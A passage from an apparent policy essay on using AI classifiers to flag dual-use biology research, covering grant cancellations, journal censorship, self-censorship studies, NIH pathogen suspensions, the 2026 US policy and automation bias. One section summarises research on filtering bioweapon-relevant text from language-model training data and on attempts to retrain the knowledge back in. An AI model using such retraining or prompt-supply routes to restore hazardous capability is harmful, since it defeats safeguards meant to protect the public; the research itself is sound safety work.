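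Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, adds that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of the government's motives. An official who uses a language model has to write down a criterion that might otherwise leave no trace. However, the government first gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record, though none mentioned the keyword searches or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to.

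The government also argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. This is a serious point, because funders have to choose, and a new administration may want different research from the last one. The US Supreme Court has allowed Congress to withhold subsidies from lobbying and to keep a family-planning program from funding abortion. McMahon accepted that officials may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had placed no such limit on the NEH and had told it to support work on minority and tribal cultures. DOGE also took back money that the agency had already awarded.

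The last of these differences also made the censorship easier to prove. The cancelled grants had already passed expert review, so the government could not plausibly say they had lost to better proposals. If officials had asked ChatGPT the same question about new applications, they could have rejected those on the same subjects, and each rejected applicant would have had trouble showing why.

The case supports the claim that a new criterion takes little effort to write and apply, although ChatGPT is a general chatbot and not a danger classifier that DOGE repurposed. DOGE needed one sentence and the agency's own short project descriptions, and it cancelled the grants within three weeks of its first meeting with the agency's leaders. The case also shows that officials may act on labels without caring whether they are correct. Funders of biology hold similar descriptions of every project they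 support, and US officials suspended some pathogen research in the same year, though on safety grounds.

### Articles blocked in China

Sorting can suppress decades-old publications as well as unfinished work like the NEH projects. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press confirmed that it had blocked readers in China from 315 articles and book reviews in *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal on modern China. A Chinese import agency had supplied the list. The items covered subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the Cultural Revolution, Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and some dated from the 1960s. The range of subjects and the inclusion of short book reviews suggest that someone had searched for sensitive terms instead of reading the articles.

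The press said at first that it had complied to keep its other publications available in China. Academics protested and threatened a boycott, and within days the press restored the articles and made them free to read. It also declined a request to block about 100 articles in another of its journals, the *Journal of Asian Studies*.

Springer Nature made the opposite choice. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had blocked at least 1,000 articles from the *Journal of Chinese Political Science* and *International Politics* on its Chinese website, all containing terms such as "Taiwan", "Tibet" or "Cultural Revolution". Springer Nature kept the block in place, saying that less than 1 percent of its content was affected, that it had to obey local distribution rules, and that this was not editorial censorship because the articles remained available everywhere else.

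Its defense has some force. If the alternative was losing the Chinese market, Chinese chemists and physicians would have lost access to research that nobody found sensitive. But the company stopped people in China from reading articles because of their subject, which fits the definition of censorship. The figure of 1 percent also understates the loss to the people most affected. A political scientist in Beijing who studies Taiwan may have lost access to much of what these journals had published on the subject.

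The published-only rule offers no protection here, since every blocked article was already public. The censors also did not need advanced software, because a word search produced a list they found good enough. A language model could make this kind of censorship harder to notice. A word search removes both sympathetic and critical articles about Taiwan, and a reader who finds almost nothing on so large a subject will suspect a block. A model that could judge each article's argument would let a censor leave the acceptable ones in place, so readers would no longer see a gap.

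### Open abstracts with locked methods

Sharma and colleagues suggest a much milder restriction, in which only approved readers could see the detailed methods of high-risk studies. They present this as a way to manage hazardous information without "reverting to gatekeeping".

Someone would still have to decide who may read the methods, and for a reader who is refused, this fits the definition of censorship. But restricting access could meet the four conditions. Most readers want to know what a paper found, while someone trying to repeat a dangerous experiment needs the protocol, so locking only the protocol would be narrower than rejecting the paper. The authors would still get credit, and other experts could still check the work. Researchers already apply for access to databases of human genetic records, a restriction that protects the people described, so approved readers would not be new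 to biology.

Requiring approval to read withheld methods would favor large institutions, as vetted access to AI models does, and could exclude small laboratories that may be closer to the next outbreak. Errors could also go unnoticed, because scientists find some of them by reading methods they had no particular reason to request. Someone would have to set up and run the approval system, too. Participants in the World Health Organization's February 2012 meeting on the H5N1 papers considered sharing the withheld details with selected recipients, but concluded that they could not set up a workable system in the time available.

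Sharma and colleagues' method is also poorly suited to choosing which papers to lock. Their classifier does not read the full methods, which they acknowledge typically contain the details most important for judging dual use. A server that relied on its flags would miss a dangerous protocol in a paper with a bland abstract, and it would lock routine procedures in a paper whose abstract mentions H5N1. Their proposal would leave titles and abstracts open, even though their main finding is that worrying information often appears there.

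A server that locked the methods of every flagged preprint would also restrict far too many papers, since by the earlier estimate fewer than one flag in ten could be correct. Locking a handful of protocols, each chosen by an expert who has read it and can explain the risk, would be much easier to defend. Readers who are refused access would also need a way to appeal, since the four conditions as stated protect only authors.

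### Leaving papers out of AI training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the proposal to remove hazardous papers from the training text of language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. Their filter used a word list and then a trained classifier, much like the two-stage screens described earlier, and it added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

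Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats and no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about these threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer cannot take them back after release. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user puts it into the prompt or the model retrieves it with a search tool.

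Leaving flagged papers out of training data does not appear to be censorship, because the papers stay online and anyone who could read them before still can. Every developer selects training text, much as every library selects books, and no author has a right to be included. Wrongly flagging a paper also does less harm here than in a funding decision, because nobody loses a grant or a publication when a developer drops one harmless paper from a very large collection.

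The opposing argument is that people increasingly find and understand research by asking a language model. If a paper is left out of the model's training data, fewer people will learn what is in it, and the rest will not know that anything is missing. The author will probably never find out either, so the third and fourth conditions fail from the start. A broad criterion could also leave a vaccine laboratory with a model that can answer few questions about the viruses the laboratory studies. A government could use the same procedure just as effectively to keep information about a famine it had caused out of training data.

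The limit that O'Brien and colleagues found somewhat weakens this second argument. A vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the papers she needs and ask about them, so someone who knows where to look can still get the knowledge. This also helps a malicious user who already has the right papers, but it is less help to one who relies on the model to find out what to look for.

As with editorial rejection, filtering restricts access more when people have no alternative. A single developer that filters its own training data cannot stop anyone from reading a paper, and users can choose another model. If a law required every developer to apply the same list, people who rely on models would have no such choice, and the list would need the same justification as any other restriction on access. Developers could partly meet that standard now by publishing their criteria and telling authors who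 ask whether the filter removed their papers. Publishing the full list of removed papers would be more open, but it would also show people looking for dangerous research where to start.

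## Self-censorship by scientists who expect to be flagged

Scientists who expect to be penalized for their work may censor themselves by changing or dropping it before a funder or publisher can block it. They respond to what they think a classifier will flag and how they think officials will act on it, so a classifier can lead to self-censorship before anyone has used it against a scientist.

### Why scientists avoid more than a rule forbids

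Suppose a virologist can choose between two harmless projects, and no rule forbids either. Counting papers, money and interest, a project on a listed virus is worth 100 points to her and one on an unlisted virus is worth 95. If a flag would take 60 points off the first project's value, perhaps by delaying a grant, she does better with the second once she thinks the chance of a flag is above about 8 percent. She would therefore switch if she expected the classifier to wrongly flag one harmless paper in ten. She has not counted the patients who might have benefited from the first project. A wrong flag does the funder almost no harm, so the funder has little reason to narrow its criterion.

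Scientists censor themselves more when they cannot predict what the classifier will flag. If the criterion is vague, they have to guess, and cautious scientists will avoid anything that resembles a listed topic, including work that a clear criterion would allow.

When US agencies began cancelling grants connected with diversity and other disfavored subjects in 2025, scientists had to guess which words would put their funding at risk. The White House said that it had not created a list of banned words and was leaving agencies to interpret the president's orders, according to NPR's *Scientists worry about free speech rights under Trump administration*. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also denied that a list existed. Yet more than 700 of the agency's multi-year grants received new titles that year to avoid terms such as "equity" and "disparity", according to R&D World's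 *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*. Higher Ed Dive reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) did not specify which keyword had triggered each of their cancellations when they had to account for them in court.

### Changing words, changing the research and leaving

A scientist who fears being flagged can reword a proposal, change the research or leave the field. Rewording makes the work harder to find, but the scientist still does it. In the other two cases, some or all of the planned research is never done.

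Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked scientists about all three. In July 2003 a US congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior, and lost by two votes. That October a committee staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sexual behavior and drug use, held by 157 researchers. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

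Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162 people involved in the controversy. Of the 82 who replied:

- 51 percent had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One now wrote about "women at risk" instead of sex workers.
- 7 percent had reframed their studies. One had given up research on single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples.
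- 17 percent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.
- Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy. Two moved to research posts with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

The article's opening summary says that a quarter of the researchers eliminated whole topics, but that figure counts both people who dropped studies and people who reframed them. Only about 14 people dropped a study, in some cases after administrators judged it politically hopeless. All but eight of the 82 researchers had applied to the NIH again, because they thought only federal grants could pay for research on the scale they wanted. This dependence may explain why rewording was so much more common than leaving.

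These answers rely on the researchers' memories of decisions up to three years old, and Kempner had no comparison group, so she could not show that the controversy caused the changes. Selection could bias the results either way, because eight people were eager to take part while three refused for fear that someone might subpoena the data. The survey also covered only people whose names had come up, so it did not measure how colleagues who merely feared being next behaved. The result is still striking because nobody in the study had lost a grant, and even the researchers who called their place on the list a badge of honor went on to censor themselves.

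### Avoiding federal money

The China Initiative's prosecutions of scientists with Chinese ties frightened a much larger group. Between December 2021 and March 2022, as the program was ending, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, reports that 61 percent had considered leaving the country and that 45 percent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

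Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form, and 65 percent worried that their Chinese collaborations would draw suspicion. Many therefore feared an error, either their own or an investigator's, and could eliminate that risk only by not applying.

Scientists who said they wanted to avoid grants may not have done so, and fear may have made people more or less likely to answer the survey. Xie, Lin and colleagues therefore also tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations on their papers, using surnames to identify people of Chinese descent. They counted 900 departures from the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The counts don't show how many scientists left out of fear, because departures were already rising before 2018, China was investing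 heavily in science, and the last two years of data fall in the pandemic.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* comes closer to measuring how scientists responded. After the NIH began investigating grant holders' foreign ties, scientists who had worked with partners in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. But two had lost access to their NIH funding for several years, so some of the fall in output came directly from the investigations rather than from self-censorship.

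### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

After the 2001 attacks, Congress passed two laws that restricted who could work with dangerous pathogens and added criminal penalties for mishandling them. One early case concerned Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who had kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that he faced prison and large fines, and described fear among prominent American bioscientists.

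In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, a method that did not depend on anyone's memory or candor. The number of papers per year and the number of people writing them both grew after 2002, contrary to fears that the research would collapse. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism...* (2010) adds that there was no mass exodus of US scientists and that the work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions.

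Each paper on the regulated pathogens cost roughly two to five times as much after the biosecurity laws as before. Casman told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per million dollars before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Self-censorship is only one possible cause. The laws added procedures that cost money however willing the scientists were, and Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the government raised funding for this research at the same time. If funding grows faster than laboratories can use it, the cost per paper rises even if nobody avoids the subject.

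Two of the other findings look more like avoidance. Authors began entering and leaving the field faster, which did not happen among scientists studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that Dias and her colleagues used for comparison. Joint papers by US and foreign scientists also became rarer in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. This work was further from what the laws were meant to control, so the decline is consistent with people avoiding more than a rule forbids. Foreign partners may have had other reasons to withdraw, however.

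### Grant language after the 2025 keyword lists

In early 2025 news outlets published lists of words that US agencies were reportedly screening for, and several teams have since measured changes in the language of grants. A study in *The BMJ* of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants found that listed words became 25 percent less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025. In 1,967 pairs of abstracts from the same grants in 2024 and 2025, listed words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. The steepest fall came between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Scientists may have acted early, or, as the next study suggests, someone may have edited some of these abstracts after the NIH had made the awards.

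Changes in new grants also reflect both scientists' choices and the agency's. The news site Grist found that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. Staff approved fewer grants on the subject, but the phrase "extreme weather" became more common, so some applicants had probably just changed their wording.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids selection bias by following NIH grants that continued from one year to the next. Of 5,461 grants whose 2024 summaries contained a term from a later NIH screening list, 39.7 percent had no such term in their 2025 summaries, compared with 0.08 percent the year before. Much of this was not self-censorship in the ordinary sense, because NIH told staff in March 2025 guidance to request the removal of diversity language before releasing money. Some scientists may still have cut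 more than the staff asked.

It is harder to tell whether the research also changed. Two reviewers read a sample of 150 summaries that had lost every listed term and agreed that 70 had dropped or redefined some of the research. Clinical trials linked to the grants changed less. By September 2026, 4.5 percent of active trials had stopped where the summary no longer named a population, such as Black or Hispanic people, compared with 2.5 percent where the summary was unchanged. A difference this small could be due to chance. A year or so is also too short to show which studies scientists decided not to propose.

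#### Papers that the lists did not cover

Economists post working papers long before journals review them, and no US agency screens these papers for words. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used 28,081 of them to test whether scientists avoid listed subjects anyway. They divided US universities by the share of their research money that comes from the federal government, and used a language model to judge whether each listed word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment. After the lists appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became about 2.5 percentage points less likely to use such words, relative to papers from the others. This is a large change, since only about 11 percent of all the papers used them. The same pattern appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which makes self-censorship a better explanation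 than cancelled grants.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. In an earlier version from February 2026, Rohner and colleagues put it at 7.5 points, using fewer papers and counting only dependence on the NSF. In the newer version, the estimate falls to 1.2 points and is no longer statistically significant when they follow individual authors and classify them by their own university.

About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so some economists may have changed their research as well as their wording. It is impossible to tell from these data, because the count would also leave out a paper that kept its subject but used none of the listed words.

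### When avoidance is useful

Oversight is meant to make scientists avoid some research. A scientist who drops a plan to make a virus resist a vaccine because she expects a reviewer to object has censored herself, and most people would approve. Scientists have also restrained themselves collectively, as when they suspended some experiments combining DNA from different organisms in 1975 and paused the H5N1 work in 2012. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* argues that research on the most dangerous pathogens must come with safety, security and accountability measures. But *Pathogen Security* cites a warning that such measures could hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

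Deciding between these views in a given case requires knowing which projects scientists gave up. Experts could read proposals from before and after a screen began, without knowing the dates, and judge which ones met the criterion. If the screen had encouraged useful caution, proposals that met the criterion would become rarer while vaccine and diagnostic research on the same pathogens held steady. A fall in that research would be a loss. Knowing what scientists did instead would also help. A team that answers the same question with a safer method, such as studying tuberculosis genes in a harmless relative of the bacterium, has given up very little.

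Because dangerous work is rare, self-censorship can stop far more harmless projects than dangerous ones. If 0.1 percent of 10,000 projects were dangerous, and fear of a flag stopped 5 of those 10 and 2 percent of the harmless projects, science would lose about 200 harmless projects, or 40 for each dangerous one stopped. That loss could be worth it if one of the five might have started a pandemic, but not if expert reviewers would have stopped all five anyway.

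Nobody has measured these quantities for a danger classifier, and none of the studies above isolates the effect of automated flagging. The researchers Kempner studied were reacting to politicians, the scientists of Chinese descent to prosecutors, and the anthrax researchers to criminal law. The keyword lists of 2025 came with executive orders and mass cancellations. A funder could learn more by introducing a classifier in some programs a year before others and comparing the proposals the two groups receive.

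### Writing around the criterion

Rewording loses less science than the other responses, but it can make the classifier miss many more dangerous papers. In the earlier example, a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity found about 47 of 53 dangerous preprints. If authors' rewording cut its sensitivity to 60 percent, it would find 32. Even a language model cannot recover details that an author has left out. Once many virologists doing harmless work describe it vaguely to avoid trouble, a vague abstract no longer stands out, and someone who wants to hide a dangerous result can write the same way.

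Rewording also distorts the statistics that builders hope to collect. Kempner noted that after researchers had reworded their abstracts, a keyword search could no longer show whether funding for sexuality research had fallen. The same problem has now affected, on a larger scale, the software that the NIH uses to report its spending in more than 300 categories. It sorts grants by their text, much as a research classifier does. Xie, Zhang and Wang looked at continuing grants in the minority health category. They found that 99.4 percent of grants with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although all of these were still receiving money. The lost labels account for about a fifth of the net fall in the category's funding in their data, and anyone reading the totals would mistake that portion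 for a real cut.

The software had applied its criterion correctly. Reviewers compared old and new summaries for 70 projects that had stopped naming a group, and judged that 63 of the new summaries, read alone, no longer met the definition of minority health research. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed the problem, because it compares a classifier's labels with the text the classifier was given. Xie, Zhang and Wang discovered the problem only because they had the earlier summaries and separate records, such as trial registrations. A court struck down the NIH directives in June 2025, but by September 2026 only 3 of 200 such projects with newer records named the group again.

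A fall in the number of flagged preprints could mean that scientists are doing less hazardous work or that they have learned what not to write. Developers who suspect self-censorship will be tempted to widen the criterion for flagging. A wider criterion flags more harmless papers, which gives more authors a reason to reword their work. The NIH may already have taken a step in this direction. According to a lawsuit, the agency built a new screen, introduced in December 2025, from words that were common in the grants it had cancelled earlier that year. A safer way to check for evasion is to have experts read a random sample of unflagged manuscripts in full.

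## Human review between a flag and a decision

The software's builders promise to classify research without censoring it. An institution that receives flags can keep that promise only if an independent reviewer examines each flag before it affects the author and has the power to dismiss it.

### What has to happen after a flag

Suppose a preprint server's classifier flags a manuscript about how a bat virus enters human cells. The server's rules then need to answer five questions:

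| Question | An arrangement that protects the author | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the flag? | Only the people who will review the manuscript | The author's employer sees it before anyone has checked it |
| Who judges the manuscript? | An expert who gains nothing from either answer | A manager who does not know the biology |
| By what standard? | Whether the text would help someone cause a stated harm | Whether the text meets the classifier's criterion |
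| Who can clear the flag? | The expert, unless someone gives written reasons for overruling her | Nobody, or nobody knows who |
| How can the author answer? | The author sees the reasons, can add facts and can appeal | The author learns only the outcome |

It is easy to set the wrong standard for reviewers. A reviewer who checks only whether a text meets a broad criterion will confirm that the software worked and uphold a flag on a vaccine study without considering whether the study is dangerous.

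### The pathogen grants that NIH suspended in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have significant consequences for society and that aimed for or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to a useful drug. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on June 18, applied the order to the agency's grants. NIH would suspend such projects at least until the government had a new policy, and would end those run by foreign groups in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. It would not accept requests for exceptions. Grant holders had until June 30 to check their own projects for research that NIH had missed.

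The NIH director's office also asked staff at the agency's infectious-disease institute to list projects that might meet the definition. The staff made a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then ordered them to submit the full list. In July the agency suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, more than earlier press reports had. In a letter to the White House that *Science* obtained, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

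There is no sign that software was involved. NIH says its staff identified the projects, and Treatment Action Group describes an internal administrative review. The case is still relevant to classifiers because software could have produced the same kind of list, and the agency would have faced the same decisions about what to do with it.

#### The agency's reason

NIH explained the suspensions in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said its leaders had asked staff only to identify projects that could fall under the definition, but staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did. Memoli corrected this to comply with the order. The pause was temporary, and the final decision on each project would follow the new oversight policy.

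This reasoning has some merit. Finding possible cases and judging them are different tasks, and it can be sensible to give them to different people. The institute's staff had helped fund these projects, so a critic could reasonably worry that they would be too quick to call the projects safe. A pause also makes sense if an experiment might create something that nobody can take back.

But NIH stopped the research before anyone with the authority to clear it had assessed the risks, and the government had not yet set up the body that would assess them. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Treatment Action Group, Memoli's order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. If the agency distrusted those reviewers, it could have asked outside experts to read the projects within a few weeks.

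#### The scientists' objections

Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards were on the list because they might make the bacterium resist treatment. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that already let the bacterium survive antibiotics or escape the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. All had passed peer review and met existing biosafety rules.

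The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that the agency had halted experiments of a kind that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. ASM also complained that agencies and their staff disagreed about how to apply the order. These organizations represent many of the people who lost money, but Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that some critics of gain-of-function research agreed with them and faulted the list for including bacterial and fungal projects that posed minimal risk to the public.

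#### What became of the awards

The temporary pause lasted more than a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, kept all research identified under the 2025 rules on hold until the agency had set its own requirements for applying the new policy. The notice does not include the number of projects or the outcome for the 172 additional awards. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) confirmed on August 12 that the suspensions were still in force.

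The pause can end only once agencies have issued guidance and set up a review body. Both were due by mid-November 2026, and the body should then review each project within 90 days where practicable. Even if the agencies met these deadlines, a 90-day review starting in mid-November would end in February 2027, about 19 months after the suspensions. By then, a laboratory whose work passes review may have lost the staff who knew how to do it.

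### When software makes the list

NIH did use software in a separate review of grants, this time for fit with its political and scientific priorities. NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025), dated December 12, requires staff to run a text analysis tool on every ongoing project and every new award. The tool looks for terms that the agency associates with grants outside its priorities. If it finds none, the award can go ahead. If it flags a project, the following steps apply:

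1. Staff read the project and compare it with the NIH director's published priorities.
2. They record which parts do not fit, and which priority each part conflicts with.
3. If they find a problem, they negotiate changes with the grant holder's institution. A memo of two or three sentences explaining the problem and the changes is usually enough.
4. Once they release the grant, a second scan checks it. If this scan flags it too, a central team assesses it and can put it on hold.
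5. If negotiation fails, staff propose ending the award. They must explain why, consider what the grant holder has already done in reliance on the money, and get the NIH director's approval.

On paper, this process is much better than the one for the pathogen grants. Staff can clear a flagged project, they must give reasons, and ending an award takes more work than clearing it. Under the guidance, research on a specific population is acceptable if it is scientifically justified, so a flagged word alone is not supposed to decide the outcome.

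The process has worked less well in practice, according to employees interviewed for Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026). Staff had to certify that grants contained no flagged terms, but they had not received the list, so some compiled their own from grants that had run into problems. One program director said that for a phrase like "diverse perspectives", either the employee had to write a justification for "diverse" or the grant holder had to replace it with a word like "various". The director did not know who made the final decision on whether a flagged word was acceptable, and an NIH spokesperson did not answer the same question. The reviews also delayed some of the funding.

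The program director spoke anonymously and objected to the policy, so this account may not describe every NIH institute. But it shows how a required human review can become a formality. An employee who must handle a flag quickly and does not know who can clear it will find it easiest to ask for a different word. NIH had told its staff that renegotiation meant more than "changing words". The guidance describes no way for a grant holder to challenge a flag except through these negotiations.

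The second scan creates another problem because it can flag a term that a reviewer has already judged justified and left in. Unless the central team sees and respects the reviewer's reasons, the grant holder has to justify the term twice. The same problem could arise if a preprint server cleared a manuscript and then screened a revised version. The new reviewer should see the earlier decision and concentrate on what has changed.

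### The US policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government policy dated July 20, 2026, now governs federally funded life-science research. It replaced lists of particular pathogens with a definition based on what the research might lead to. Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have significant negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

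- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

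These closely resemble the outcomes in the 2012 DURC rules. The policy is broader than the 2025 executive order in some respects. The order applied only if researchers sought or achieved an outcome, while the policy also covers a substantial risk of one. It also adds animals and plants to the outcome about susceptibility, which previously mentioned only people.

#### Potential and prohibited research

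The policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund "potential" dangerous research, but only after reviewers have checked that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. A project is in the "potential" category if it could have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences for society. "Potential" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The category therefore works like a flag, marking a project for review without deciding that it is dangerous.

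The definition of a biological agent includes any microbe, or part of one, that can cause disease in a living organism or spoil food or materials. Many ordinary experiments change such a microbe in one of the seven ways. The main way to exclude ordinary experiments is therefore the requirement of serious consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a costly loss of crops. A classifier could often detect from an abstract that an experiment made a bacterium resist a drug. Judging whether the resistant strain could overwhelm hospitals would be much harder, because that depends on how the strain spreads, how the laboratory contains it and which other drugs still work.

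#### Who reviews what

Scientists assess their own proposals and state in writing whether they meet either definition. If a project may meet one, the scientist and a review committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan that changes the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

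The project then goes to a single national board, the independent third-party review body. Its members will be officials and experts in fields including microbiology, vaccines and other countermeasures, ethics and law enforcement. The policy requires the board to name its members and report annually on its recommendations. The board advises the funding agency, which makes the decision.

This solves some of the problems of 2025. The scientist contributes to the assessment, so the board hears facts that an abstract would leave out. There is also now a body whose job is to judge flagged projects. That body's independence is less certain, because the agencies whose funding it reviews will set it up. The policy also does not describe an appeal for scientists whose projects the board or agency rejects, or set a deadline for the agency's own decision.

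#### Audits and penalties

Each year, the board may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, the written statements in which scientists declare that their proposals are not dangerous research. If 10 of 10,000 statements were wrong, a random audit of 2,500 would be expected to reach two or three of the wrong ones, or about one per 1,000 audits. The agencies must separately look for dangerous projects that scientists and institutions failed to identify.

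Both tasks involve reading many proposals to find very few problems, the kind of work classifiers are supposed to reduce. The policy contains no plan for automated screening, however. Its AI provision sets up a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. But NIH already scans its awards for words connected with its priorities, so it has a routine it could adapt. If it did, it would matter whether a flag led to an audit or directly to a suspension.

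A scientist who discovers during a project that it may be dangerous must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. Penalties for breaking the rules include immediate loss of federal funding and a ban of up to five years on new life-science funding. A scientist can face both for lying or for failing to recognize and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. An official or institution that wrongly flags a harmless project faces no penalty. The people who make the first judgment therefore have good reason to flag anything doubtful, and the board may spend much of its time on projects that did not need review.

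#### Supporters and critics

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presents the policy as fulfilling a promise of strong and transparent oversight. He argues that some research is too risky to do at all. GAO, which audits for Congress, supports part of this case in *High Risk Research* (2026). It found broad agreement that enhancing potential pandemic pathogens creates risks of accident and misuse, but no broad agreement on how far such work has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

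Critics mostly accept the need for oversight but object to the breadth of the ban. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

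Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, is also unsure what the policy will do. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". This uncertainty is a more serious concern for software than for a committee, which can discuss a vague definition and adjust its view as it sees more cases. A classifier needs a written criterion from the start, and whoever writes it will settle the disputed questions for thousands of proposals at once.

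### Why reviewers agree with software

Human review also fails if reviewers simply accept what the software suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. An institution has to guard against both this and the different failure that affected the pathogen grants, where a superior overruled reviewers who disagreed with the list.

Doctors have shown this bias in experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less misled by wrong suggestions, but still classified fewer than half of those scans correctly.

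Language models can have a similar effect. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, so training alone does not seem to be enough to prevent this effect.

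When people see the suggestion also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had volunteers judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced the volunteers' accuracy more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

None of these experiments tested biosecurity reviewers, who may be more skeptical of software than doctors or volunteers are. But reviewers have an additional reason to agree with a flag. If a reviewer clears a paper that later helps someone cause harm, people will blame her, while few will notice if she wrongly upholds a flag on a harmless one. She may also never find out whether a paper she held back was dangerous, whereas a doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right.

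### Rules for handling a flag

#### Read before seeing the flag

Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the classifier's score or explanation, so that the software has less influence on their first reading. They can then read the explanation, in case it points to something they missed, and record any change of mind.

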